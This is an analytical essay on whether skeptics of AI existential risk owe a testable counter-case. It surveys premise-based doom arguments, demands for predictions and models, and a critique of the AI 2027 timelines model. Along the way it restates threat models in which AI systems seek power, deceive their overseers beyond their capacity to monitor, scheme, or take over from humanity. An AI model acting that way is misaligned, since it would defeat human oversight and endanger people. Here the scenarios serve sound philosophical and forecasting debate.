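# Whether AI risk skeptics owe a canonical statement of their own counter-case

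## The demand made of those who warn about AI, and the standards it set

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, or permanently take away its control of the future, are often told to put their argument into one clear statement that others can test. Do the people who reject the warning owe a statement of the same kind? A person can answer yes or no, whatever they believe about the danger.

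AI risk proponents, who give the warning, argue that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. AI risk skeptics reject that claim or consider it unsupported, though many of them expect AI to have large effects and cause lesser harms. The label "skeptic" can be pejorative. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, borrowed the vocabulary of science denial and wrote that many "deniers" of AI risk call themselves skeptics. Here, the word simply means a person who doubts the claim.

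The best-known warning about AI is one sentence long. In May 2023, as Field recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability, and the experts who do give one disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). The figures come from a web page of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and are more useful for showing the range of opinion than as considered forecasts. People can also warn about AI without predicting disaster. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström sees a substantial risk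 of an AI apocalypse within a decade or so but does not claim that it will happen, and he complains of science professors who confuse the two claims.

Longer arguments lie behind the sentence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the case to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six premises, which Thorstad (2026) restates and labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems, whose goals are ones people would want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek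 power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

### Where skeptics part company with the argument

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes skeptics who do not expect anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of them put the chance very low but above zero, and they typically agree that such a system could do harm if it existed. Cappelen and colleagues call the outcome these skeptics expect a "technical plateau", in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. They distinguish it from a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans the research. Anyone who counts on a ban for safety presumably already takes the danger seriously.

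Other skeptics grant that AI may become very capable but expect people to stay in charge of it. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, whose answers fell into two clusters, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Respondents who held these beliefs also tended to think that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Doubts about capability were at least as common, with 42% agreeing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and Field warns that opinions in this area go out of date within a few years. Still, the answers show that much skepticism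 is mild. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth of respondents held both views.

Some skeptics think nobody can know how AI will turn out, so they have no forecast of safety to offer either. One commenter under *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a 2023 forum post, saw "radical uncertainty" about where the technology leads and what an AGI would want, and dismissed any mathematics on the subject as "pretense of knowledge".

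Some people agree with parts of each camp's case. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, disagrees with most effective altruists about the risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many proponents belong to it.) In a forum post, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) accepted that AIs will eventually be able to defeat all of humanity combined, that they may well end up with substantially different values, and that a dramatic transformation within ten years was plausible. He disagreed about much of the rest, including how likely AIs are to act as one near-perfectly coordinated front against humans, and whether humanity gets only one critical try at alignment.

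### Objections and counter-cases

A skeptic can attack an argument by undercutting it or by rebutting it. Suppose a passer-by sees a bakery with its lights off and concludes that it is closed. A neighbour who remarks that the baker never switches the front lights on before noon undercuts the argument, removing the reason for thinking the bakery closed but leaving open whether it is. A second neighbour, who has just come out with a warm loaf, can rebut the argument by giving a reason to think the conclusion false.

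Thorstad's paper is a clear case of undercutting. Much of the proponents' argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so that AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, since Thorstad also cares about other things. The paper concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the stronger claim. Even if Thorstad is right about all of them, a catastrophe could still happen, through power-seeking or some other route.

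Good evidence of a technical plateau would be a rebuttal. A counter-case uses rebuttals like this to make a positive argument that AI will probably not cause an existential catastrophe. But a proponent who puts the risk at 10% also thinks that catastrophe will probably not happen, so a skeptic who wants to contradict that proponent has to argue for a figure well under 10%.

### Explicit premises

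Critics have asked proponents for several different things, all under the name of a clear argument. In 2023 David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, asked on Twitter whether there was a "canonical source" for the argument for "AGI ruin", preferably one with premises and a conclusion. He wanted to see how the argument worked and was not a declared skeptic. Yudkowsky, probably the most prominent pessimist, replied. Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought the two had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers kept asking for a central chain of reasoning while Yudkowsky kept pointing to lists of relevant considerations.

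Bensinger (2023) answered Chalmers with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Bensinger was a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The argument concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at a human level. Bensinger says the first three premises hold "as a strong default" if there are no breakthroughs in alignment. The third also assumes no breakthrough in global coordination.

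1. Such systems will want to kill everyone, given the chance, if they grasp the situation they are in and human survival is not an end for them.
2. They will not value human survival as an end.
3. Developers will scale early systems of this kind to the point where they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first, then, given the first three premises, early systems will very likely kill all humans.
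5. Breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

The conclusion is that early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone. Bensinger added that nobody's real reasons look like this. People expect ruin because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and they differ on which lines carry the most weight.

Commenters on *An artificially structured argument* immediately used its numbering to respond to particular premises. One reader disputed premise 1, arguing that an AI indifferent to human survival has no reason to want people dead until it is confident that it can replace all the human activity that keeps it running. The same reader objected that premise 3 combines two separate abilities, understanding one's situation and being able to kill everyone. Another asked whether "par-human reasoning" meant the reasoning of one human or of all humanity, and if one, which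 one. A statement meets the standard of explicit premises when readers can find the step they reject, understand its terms, and see what happens to the conclusion without it.

### A model open to test

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted a mathematical model rather than premises in words. In May 2023 he argued on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast, that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case", according to the episode description that Cowen (2023) reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*. *Tyler Cowen's challenge* excerpts the episode, in which he said he had asked well-informed people for any "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end, and that nobody had made one in some twenty years of serious discussion. He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, which both have many models. Nobody has to like those models, but anyone can look at their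 assumptions, and researchers test them against data.

What would have counted? Forum readers made some attempts at an answer, and these help to fix the standard. One built a small simulation in which alignment rises at first and then falls rapidly, once the AI's skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. The builder sent it to Cowen, who by the builder's account agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Another reader pointed to Carlsmith's six premises and doubted that Cowen would like them. They do yield a number. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the overall risk is the product of six probabilities:

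P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Six steps at 80% each multiply to about 26%, and six at 60% to under 5%, so modest differences on each step produce a large difference in the result. But the inputs are judgments that aren't based on any measurement. Cowen wanted a model with explicit quantities and assumptions, whose output could be checked against data. A crude model would do, and judging by the COVID comparison, so would one that turned out to be wrong.

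Cowen also said that no idea should be dismissed because it lacks a model. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a harsher version of the demand. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are closer to religion than to science, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, so the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence is unfounded speculation. Cowen treats a missing model as a reason to ask for one, while Andreessen treats it as grounds for rejecting the claim, which an undercutting objection can't justify by itself.

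### A representative text

Barnett wanted to write a full reply to the standard argument for AI risk, but he could not find that argument. His disagreements were "all over the place", and which of them mattered depended on whom he was talking to. On 15 December 2023 he asked the Effective Altruism Forum for the best article, or set of articles, making a well-reasoned and comprehensive case that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%, so that he could quote it and answer it directly.

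Carlsmith's report was the obvious candidate, but Barnett hesitated because Carlsmith had at first put the risk before 2070 at only 5%, and people with much higher estimates might not recognise the report as their own view. Carlsmith later raised the figure, though Barnett could not tell whether he had found new arguments or grown more confident in the old ones. Following a reader's suggestion, Barnett leaned towards "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover" and "Scheming AIs", because they seemed closest to a detailed case that researchers were still comfortable endorsing. He preferred to leave aside Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" because MIRI's views had already drawn plenty of criticism, although he disagreed with it more strongly. Barnett later co-wrote a skeptical essay.

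An argument with numbered premises may still represent only one person's view. Bensinger doubted that the premises he had listed had a single canonical source. A canonical statement, in the useful sense, is a text that a side accepts as a fair version of its argument and that opponents can answer. The text is representative if, once someone answers it, a good part of the side agrees that its own reasons have been attacked, rather than replying that nobody serious believes that version.

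### Advance predictions

The remaining demand came from critics of MIRI on the forums where its staff publish. They wanted surprising predictions that anyone could check before a catastrophe, since no one could use a forecast of extinction as a test after it came true. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Barnett argued that if MIRI's understanding of the world is good enough to support high confidence in doom, it should also yield novel predictions about the years before. He did not dispute that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he would not accept a probability of doom above 80% without such predictions.

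Yudkowsky's answer, as Barnett reports it, is that "predicting endpoints is easier than predicting intermediate points". Barnett called that a cop-out. Others in the thread defended it, arguing that forecasters can say something about the climate in 2100 but nothing about the weather in two months, and that people guessed humans would fly, because birds do, long before anybody had a working design. One commenter replied to the climate example that a forecast for 2100 does not include tomorrow's weather but nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. On that view, critics can ask for the intermediate predictions that follow from a theory of doom, but not for arbitrary ones.

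Another critic argued from probability theory that evidence can raise confidence in a theory only if the theory made that evidence more likely than its rivals did. So if MIRI's staff had grown more confident because of what they saw, the critic said, their theory must have been making predictions all along, and some other observation would have counted against it. A reader objected that mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. The critic conceded this and said the argument applied to empirical evidence.

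To meet this standard, a prediction has to be on record before the event and specific enough to fail. It also has to differ from what the other side would predict, because a forecast that everybody shares cannot favour anyone's theory. Barnett said he would not apply the word "unfalsifiable" to one proponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who had often published detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo thanked him but disputed the charge against MIRI, arguing that when two theories predict the same things, they are equally unfalsifiable.

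## The argument that skeptics owe the same in return

The demand for advance predictions prompted an argument that skeptics owe something too. The 2023 post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* on LessWrong, a forum where many proponents write, suggested that OpenAI stake its reputation on public, testable claims about its ability to control AI. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that the worriers could make surprising, falsifiable predictions themselves without OpenAI, apart from "we're all going to die", and everyone would then see whether their theories had any content. 1a3orn thought attempts to do so had largely failed.

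Another participant, apparently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that proponents had been making such predictions for about a decade. They had said that AGI would come within people's lifetimes, that there would probably be no new "AI winter" (a slump in funding and interest), that advanced AI would be one general system acting as an agent, and that companies and nations would race to build it at the expense of safety. Many people disagreed at the time. A third participant pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had forecast much of this in the 1990s, and Kokotajlo agreed that they deserved even more credit than Yudkowsky. A person can expect powerful, agentic AI soon without expecting a disaster, so these correct predictions give little reason to favour the theory that AI will end in one.

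### The burning room

Kokotajlo's main argument used the meme of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who warn the dog predict that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and brighter, and the dog will eventually die. Someone who expects the fire to die down disagrees with them about the next few minutes, so they will soon find out who is right. But someone who agrees about the fire and the heat, and thinks the dog will somehow survive, expects the same observations as they do until the end, so thermometer readings can't show who is right.

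On this account, a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. Proponents made falsifiable predictions relative to people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, or who expected a collection of tools. They made none relative to optimists, who also expected unified, agentic AGI but thought it would turn out well. The relation is symmetric, so the optimists made no falsifiable predictions relative to the proponents either.

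Probability theory gives the point an exact form. Let D be a theory on which AI ends in catastrophe, S a theory on which it does not, and E whatever people observe next year. Then

P(D | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | S)] × [P(D) / P(S)]

The left side is the odds between the theories after the observation, and the last fraction is the odds before it. If both theories give E the same probability, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, which is neither side's fault.

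1a3orn thought the fire was a poor comparison. People warned of a deadly asteroid would want to know where in the sky to look before they moved into underground bunkers, and they would expect a prophet of supernatural doom to perform a few miracles first. 1a3orn argued that people who hadn't demanded such evidence in the past fell for cults. 1a3orn was thinking particularly of MIRI, as Barnett later was, and believed its staff put the chance of doom above 99%.

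Kokotajlo said the crux was which analogy fits better. But the asteroid example, like the fire, depends on what the rival believes. Observing the asteroid's positions in the sky can settle an argument with someone who doubts it exists, but not with someone who accepts its orbit and expects it to do no harm, because that person would predict the same positions.

When two theories agree about everything people can observe in time, Kokotajlo proposed choosing between them by evaluating the arguments, building models and examining their assumptions, and comparing how simple the theories are. This puts pressure on skeptics, because people can compare two arguments only if both are available to read. In Kokotajlo's view, proponents had been much more willing than their critics to write their arguments down and let others attack the premises.

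Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine the roles reversed. One camp publishes long arguments with many premises for why AGI will probably go well by default, and makes various predictions. Its opponents are a scattered group who worry about AI but criticize the other camp's case instead of making their own. They say there is too little evidence "for such a crazy view", ask for a falsifiable claim, and cheer whenever a prediction fails. A reader who finds these imagined worriers evasive should find real skeptics evasive when they behave the same way.

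The description of skeptics as scattered has some support. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that criticism of the existential-risk view appears particularly in popular media, and name the AI researcher Timnit Gebru among the critics. Still, Kokotajlo wrote in 2023, before some of the longer skeptical texts came out, and the thought experiment depends on an accurate account of who has written what.

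### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

In the 2024 thread where Barnett criticised MIRI for making no novel predictions, Kokotajlo again argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. One commenter preferred the ordinary definition, that a theory is falsifiable if some empirical test could logically contradict it. Under that definition, falsifiability is a property of a single theory, so one theory can be falsifiable while its rival is not. The commenter's example was a theory that the sky is not green and a rival theory that it may or may not be green. Seeing a green sky would refute the first theory, but the second is compatible with any colour.

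The equation above shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the permissive theory gives green and not-green an even chance each, while the stricter theory rules out green. If the sky turns out not to be green, the odds move two to one in favour of the stricter theory, and if it turns out green, the stricter theory is refuted. The stricter theory gains support because its prediction could have failed. Kokotajlo answered that people who call the permissive theory untestable are implicitly comparing it with its negation, which may permit just as much. Both points are correct. Evidence always tests one theory against another, but some theories are open to much more testing than others.

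The commenter's other example, which is closer to the dispute about AI, pairs "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". A return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but a day without one refutes neither. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who believes the first claim must give some probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against it. Similarly, if one theory gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance each year and a rival gives it none, each year without a catastrophe reduces the first theory's odds relative to the rival by a tenth. After ten such years, it would have about 35% of its original odds. But most proponents expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than past ones. Both sides expect no catastrophe before such systems exist, so quiet years until then don't change the odds.

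By the ordinary definition, "AI will never cause an existential catastrophe" is highly falsifiable, since a catastrophe would refute it, but that doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand. The asymmetry helps a skeptic only if their view rules out something in the next few years that the proponent's view allows. For example, a skeptic might hold that AI systems will stop improving well short of superintelligence. That skeptic can fairly say their view is at greater risk of being refuted, but has to state it first, because nobody can tell how much an unstated view rules out. The objection to symmetry therefore works for skeptics who have put a definite forecast on record, and gives the others a reason to do so.

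Kokotajlo also conceded that falsifiability can be a fair way to judge people, since fortune-tellers and pundits often carefully avoid predicting anything their audience would not. MIRI should then be judged by whether it commits itself less than the people one might otherwise trust. Kokotajlo thought it did better than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who work on AI risk.

### Häggström's mirror image

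Relative falsifiability doesn't settle which theory people should believe when the evidence can't decide between them. Some skeptics have assumed that they should believe the skeptics' theory. In a February 2017 blog post, Häggström named this habit "vulgopopperianism", after the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper stressed that some pairs of hypotheses are asymmetric. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "at least one non-white swan exists". Häggström defines a vulgopopperian as someone who knows a little of this theory and is fond of such asymmetries. Given two competing hypotheses, a vulgopopperian always finds an asymmetry that puts nearly all the burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike, and takes the other to be correct until somebody produces a conclusive proof.

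Häggström had two colleagues in Gothenburg in mind, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised his work at a seminar in 2016. All three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle. They disagreed about two hypotheses:

- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

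Häggström says Lappin and Dubhashi treated superintelligence like the non-white swan, so that H1 would stand until someone built a superintelligence. They dismissed the evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". One proposal was to scan the human brain and copy its computational structure to faster hardware, and by his account they set it aside just by mentioning a potential complication.

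Häggström then imagined a vulgopopperian on the other side, called O.V. If superintelligence is out of reach, O.V. says, there must be a reason, such as a mathematical proof that no algorithm can find a suitable design except by searching blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. O.V. argues that nobody has found such an obstacle, so everyone should accept H2. Until someone finds one, O.V. adds, the arguments for H1 show only that H1 is logically possible.

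Häggström says explicitly that he does not defend O.V., whose rule is as arbitrary as the one it mirrors. He thought neither hypothesis was obviously more plausible at the outset and that people should treat the two alike. The mirror image is therefore an objection to anyone who takes H1 for granted, but not to a skeptic who has weighed the evidence on both sides and finds H1 more likely. H1 and H2 also don't cover the whole dispute, since they concern only whether and when superintelligence is achievable. A skeptic could accept H2 and still think people will keep such a system under control, though it would be just as arbitrary to assume control until a system escapes.

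When someone asked Dubhashi whether even a small probability of H2 might deserve attention given the stakes, he answered sarcastically that he also ignored the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world. Häggström replied that the cases differ crucially. Giddings and Mangano had given strong arguments that the probability of catastrophe from CERN's collider is small, but for AI he knew of nothing comparable, only an "intuitive hunch". In the terms used earlier, CERN had a rebutting argument, while the AI skeptics were relying on the lack of one against them. Dubhashi then asked whether one has to compute a probability for every scenario, however crazy, before calling other things more pressing.

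### Safety as the extraordinary claim

Some proponents go further than Häggström and put the heavier burden on skeptics. Andreessen used the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof against them, and they apply it to skeptics instead. A forum post, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, derives the danger from five "axioms": AI gets better and never worse; intelligence always helps; nobody knows how to align AI; resources are finite, so AI will compete with people for them; and nobody can stop an AI that has become more intelligent than humans. The post argues that if these are true, ruin is the ordinary expectation and the claim that AI will be safe is the extreme one. It adds that skeptics tend to picture one disaster and find it improbable, when there is a vast range of ways to fail.

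One commenter raises a strong objection. Everyone who reasons their way to a conclusion sees it as the natural consequence of the evidence, so by this test no claim would ever look extraordinary to the person making it. The commenter also questions the axioms. Continued improvement in AI does not mean it will soon surpass humans, and competition for resources depends on the AI's goals. The claim that nobody can stop it is counterintuitive to most people and needs an argument. The post also begins with the modest claim that AI could be harmful, which is indeed ordinary, and ends with an AI that outcompetes humanity and cannot be stopped. Most of the argument is needed to get from the first claim to the second.

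Richard Ngo and Wei Dai, who both took AI risk seriously, had a better exchange about the burden of proof in the comments on Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held that whoever proposes a way for the world to end bears that burden, and that calling AI more dangerous than anything before it was "an incredibly bold claim". Dai, a longtime writer on the subject, replied that civilisation's capacity to damage itself has grown with its power, as the world wars, nuclear weapons, man-made pandemics and climate change show, and that superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything the world has seen. Dai described this as "just extrapolating a clear trend", and compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who assumes that nuclear weapons will not greatly increase the risk of devastation, because that would be unprecedented and everyone would work to prevent it.

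Whether catastrophe or harmlessness is the extraordinary claim about AI depends on the comparison. Catastrophe looks extraordinary compared with past prophecies of the end of the world, and skeptics can appeal to its low prior probability. But technology has become ever more destructive, and given that record, it seems odd to claim that the most powerful technology of all will be harmless. Dai's trend is evidence that the risk is rising, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, and humanity has so far survived every danger on his list. The trend is therefore a reason for skeptics not to assume that AI is safe, but it doesn't mean they need extraordinary proof that it is.

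Skeptics sometimes try to avoid the choice by appealing to experience alone. They argue that AI has caused no catastrophe so far, so there is no reason to expect one. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a fictional dialogue, a Ponzi scheme's spokesperson reasons this way. Past investors got their money back with a large profit, so the spokesperson predicts the same return for future investors and calls the prediction purely empirical. Another character, the Epistemologist, answers that every prediction relies on some theory to connect it with past observations. The skeptics' theory is that future AI systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter for safety. That theory may be true, but it is open to argument, and so is Dai's assumption that the trend will continue.

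Being unable to predict how AI will turn out is no reason to expect it to be safe either. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises a passage from Marginal Revolution, the blog that Cowen co-writes. The passage says that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that going ahead with fire was good nevertheless. The critic summarises the inference as "Therefore, it'll be fine".

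### From inconsistency to an obligation

Put together, the case for symmetry has four steps:

1. A critic who rejects the warning because it lacks testable predictions, or a clear argument, holds that a view about AI's future needs these things to deserve belief.
2. The belief that AI will probably not cause an existential catastrophe is also a view about AI's future.
3. Nobody may take that belief for granted while the evidence is silent.
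4. So a critic who holds the belief must supply the same things for it, or give up the standard.

Barnett is a good test of this argument. In 2024 he asked MIRI for novel predictions, and in November 2025 he, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they had "no standard argument to respond to", and no single text that unites those who worry about AI safety. To be consistent, Barnett must give predictions and explicit reasons for his own view. He had made a start in the 2024 thread, where he put the chance of doom this century below 20% and described a gradual handover of control to AIs rather than a sudden takeover. But he can't produce a text that represents all skeptics on his own, because other skeptics would have to accept it.

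Some critics have at least tried to follow their own rule. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, criticises short AGI timelines for lacking evidence and points to its author's own basic argument that AI risk is neither important, neglected nor tractable.

Kokotajlo sometimes wrote as though the charge applied to skeptics as a group. In his short history of the debate, "everyone else" first said that AGI was not coming and would not kill everyone if it did, then admitted that it was coming, and then dismissed the prediction of doom as unfalsifiable. The complaint is fair if one person did all of this, but nobody has contradicted themselves if some people made the failed forecast and others made the point about falsifiability. Barnett and 1a3orn demanded predictions, but that standard does not bind critics who never asked for any. Proponents can use the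 same defence. MIRI is an organisation with a communications strategy and can answer for its staff, but nobody speaks for proponents in general. If skeptics owe no common text for that reason, Barnett and his co-authors have no right to demand one from everybody who worries about AI.

Even when the argument is aimed at a single critic who has set an unfair standard, that critic can withdraw the standard instead of meeting it, which removes the inconsistency without making a case for safety. 1a3orn pointed to another limit, writing that the absence of predictions was a warning sign about MIRI even if Yann LeCun and other skeptics also made unfalsifiable claims. Similarly, an overweight doctor's advice to lose weight may still be good. Step 2 can also fail, because a critic who says only that the argument for doom does not work need not believe that AI is safe.

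A duty to make a positive case for safety would need a different basis, and Häggström's own example suggests one. People who run a collider expose everyone else to whatever risk it carries, so there is good reason to expect a safety argument from them. *Shifting the burden of proof* applies this idea to AI, proposing that developers of the most advanced systems should have to provide evidence of their models' safety for a government body to review. That duty applies to developers even if they have never mocked anyone's predictions, but not to a philosopher or newspaper columnist who doubts the risk.

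Commentators may still owe something smaller, a clear statement of what they mean. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* says it is usually unclear what philosophers mean when they confidently dismiss AI risk. They may think the risk is negligible, or they may think people should ignore it even though it is not. Evidence about AI could change the mind of someone who holds the first view, but the second calls for an argument about how to act under uncertainty. Nobody can answer a skeptic's dismissal properly until the skeptic says which view they hold, and they could do that in a sentence.

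## The argument that a critic owes only good objections

Critics who say only that a particular argument for catastrophe fails, and who never asked anyone for predictions or a model, escape the charge of inconsistency. They also have a positive defence, because an undercutting objection can be sound whoever makes it. If one step of an argument doesn't follow from the step before, the argument has that flaw whatever else the critic has written, and even if the critic has no view about AI's future.

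### Whether it matters who objects

The blogger Zack Davis defended this principle on LessWrong in 2025, in an argument about blog comments in general. Some prominent users had complained about people who write many critical comments and few posts. Davis took them to be comparing such people to coaches who don't play the sport and builders who don't build.

Davis answered with the example of a mistake he had made. He had implied in a post that the continuous functions on the real line form a normed space under the uniform norm, which is the least upper bound of a function's absolute value. This was false, because a norm must give every function a finite size and f(x) = x is unbounded. A commenter pointed out the error. Davis argued that the correction would have been worth exactly as much from a professor, a school dropout, a language model, or even a program that printed random characters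 and produced the same sentence by chance. Once readers can check the text, its source gives them no further evidence about whether it is right.

Davis made an exception for readers who can't check whether a criticism is correct. An aspiring athlete who can't tell good advice from bad is right to prefer a coach who has played. But he saw no reason to treat writing posts as the relevant experience for writing comments, since both are just writing. He also allowed that a website might care about things other than correctness, such as keeping its authors motivated, and so might have a reason to discourage people who only criticise.

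Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, replied that most subjects are less tidy than normed spaces. He argued that where claims are hard to verify, criticism is easy to produce, often wrong and slow to evaluate, so a critique usually amounts to a request for a long exchange. An author has to choose which critics to engage with, and good original work is evidence that a critic will be worth the time. Another commenter countered that most critics would be happy with an "oops, good pickup" rather than an exchange, and asked why people couldn't judge critics by their earlier critiques.

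AI risk is one of the untidy subjects, so Habryka's point applies to it. But the point is about an author's limited time, so it may excuse a proponent from answering a stranger without showing that the stranger is wrong. It also doesn't require the stranger to write a counter-case, since good original work on some other question would be evidence of competence too.

A separate dispute concerned *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence that a group of forecasters including Kokotajlo published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had asked a critic to write a scenario in return. One participant defended the request by comparing the debate to a shared room that had needed redecorating for years. If one person finally does the work and the others, who never helped, only criticize it, the participant argued, the decorator is entitled to ask them to paint a bit of wall. An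 opponent replied that if the decorator brings in potted plants and somebody is allergic to them, the allergy is a valid complaint, and "then you should have decorated" is a bad answer to it.

Another opponent worried that obliging critics to write a full counter-case would drive away people who offer useful objections without one. Some would write it, but others would stop criticizing or never start, and nobody knows which group is larger. The defender had seen no sign that such requests reduced criticism, but neither side had data. People who have worked to state their own case have earned a hearing when they ask critics for a counter-case, but the merit of an objection doesn't depend on whether the critic agrees to write one.

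### A critic with no rival forecast

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published soon after the *AI 2027* scenario, is a thorough critique of this kind. It examines the computer model behind the scenario's dates, focusing on the forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply. The pseudonymous author is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI and offered no competing model.

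The simpler version of the model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecasters took a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in early 2025 and projected it forward to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. They gave roughly 40% weight to ordinary exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at a fixed interval, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

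The write-up gave no equation for this second curve, so titotal derived one. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, a starting horizon H₀ grows after time t to

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (T₀) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (α = 0.1), infinitely many doublings take a total of T₀/α, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, and for 2030 the formula returns a complex number. The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/α, so an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. A Reddit user had tried something similar, cutting the starting horizon in the forecasters' code to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

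The data gave little reason to accept the strange shape of the superexponential curve. titotal fitted METR's 11 data points with that curve and with another that had the same number of free parameters, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet by 2030 the superexponential curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Each curve yields two dates for a superhuman coder, because two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, set different thresholds, 1.5 months and 10 years of human work respectively.

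| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, without reaching infinity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
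| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six. They are there to show how little the data rule out, which is an undercutting objection in a pure form. Nothing in the table suggests that superhuman coders are far away.

### What the forecasters conceded and disputed

The forecasters had offered bounties for corrections and paid titotal $500. Replying first in the comments, Lifland accepted several mistakes and challenged others to do better, but added that critiques without a better model were "helpful too". The AI Futures Project's longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, conceded that a graph the group had circulated did not come from the model, and that one of the group's arguments for superexponential growth was flawed.

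The most consequential error was in the part of the code that represents AI speeding up AI research. titotal ran this part backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost from AI tools was 3–30%. The AI Futures Project traced the mismatch to a bug, and fixing it moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. With Lifland's settings, this fix and other corrections, many of them from a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

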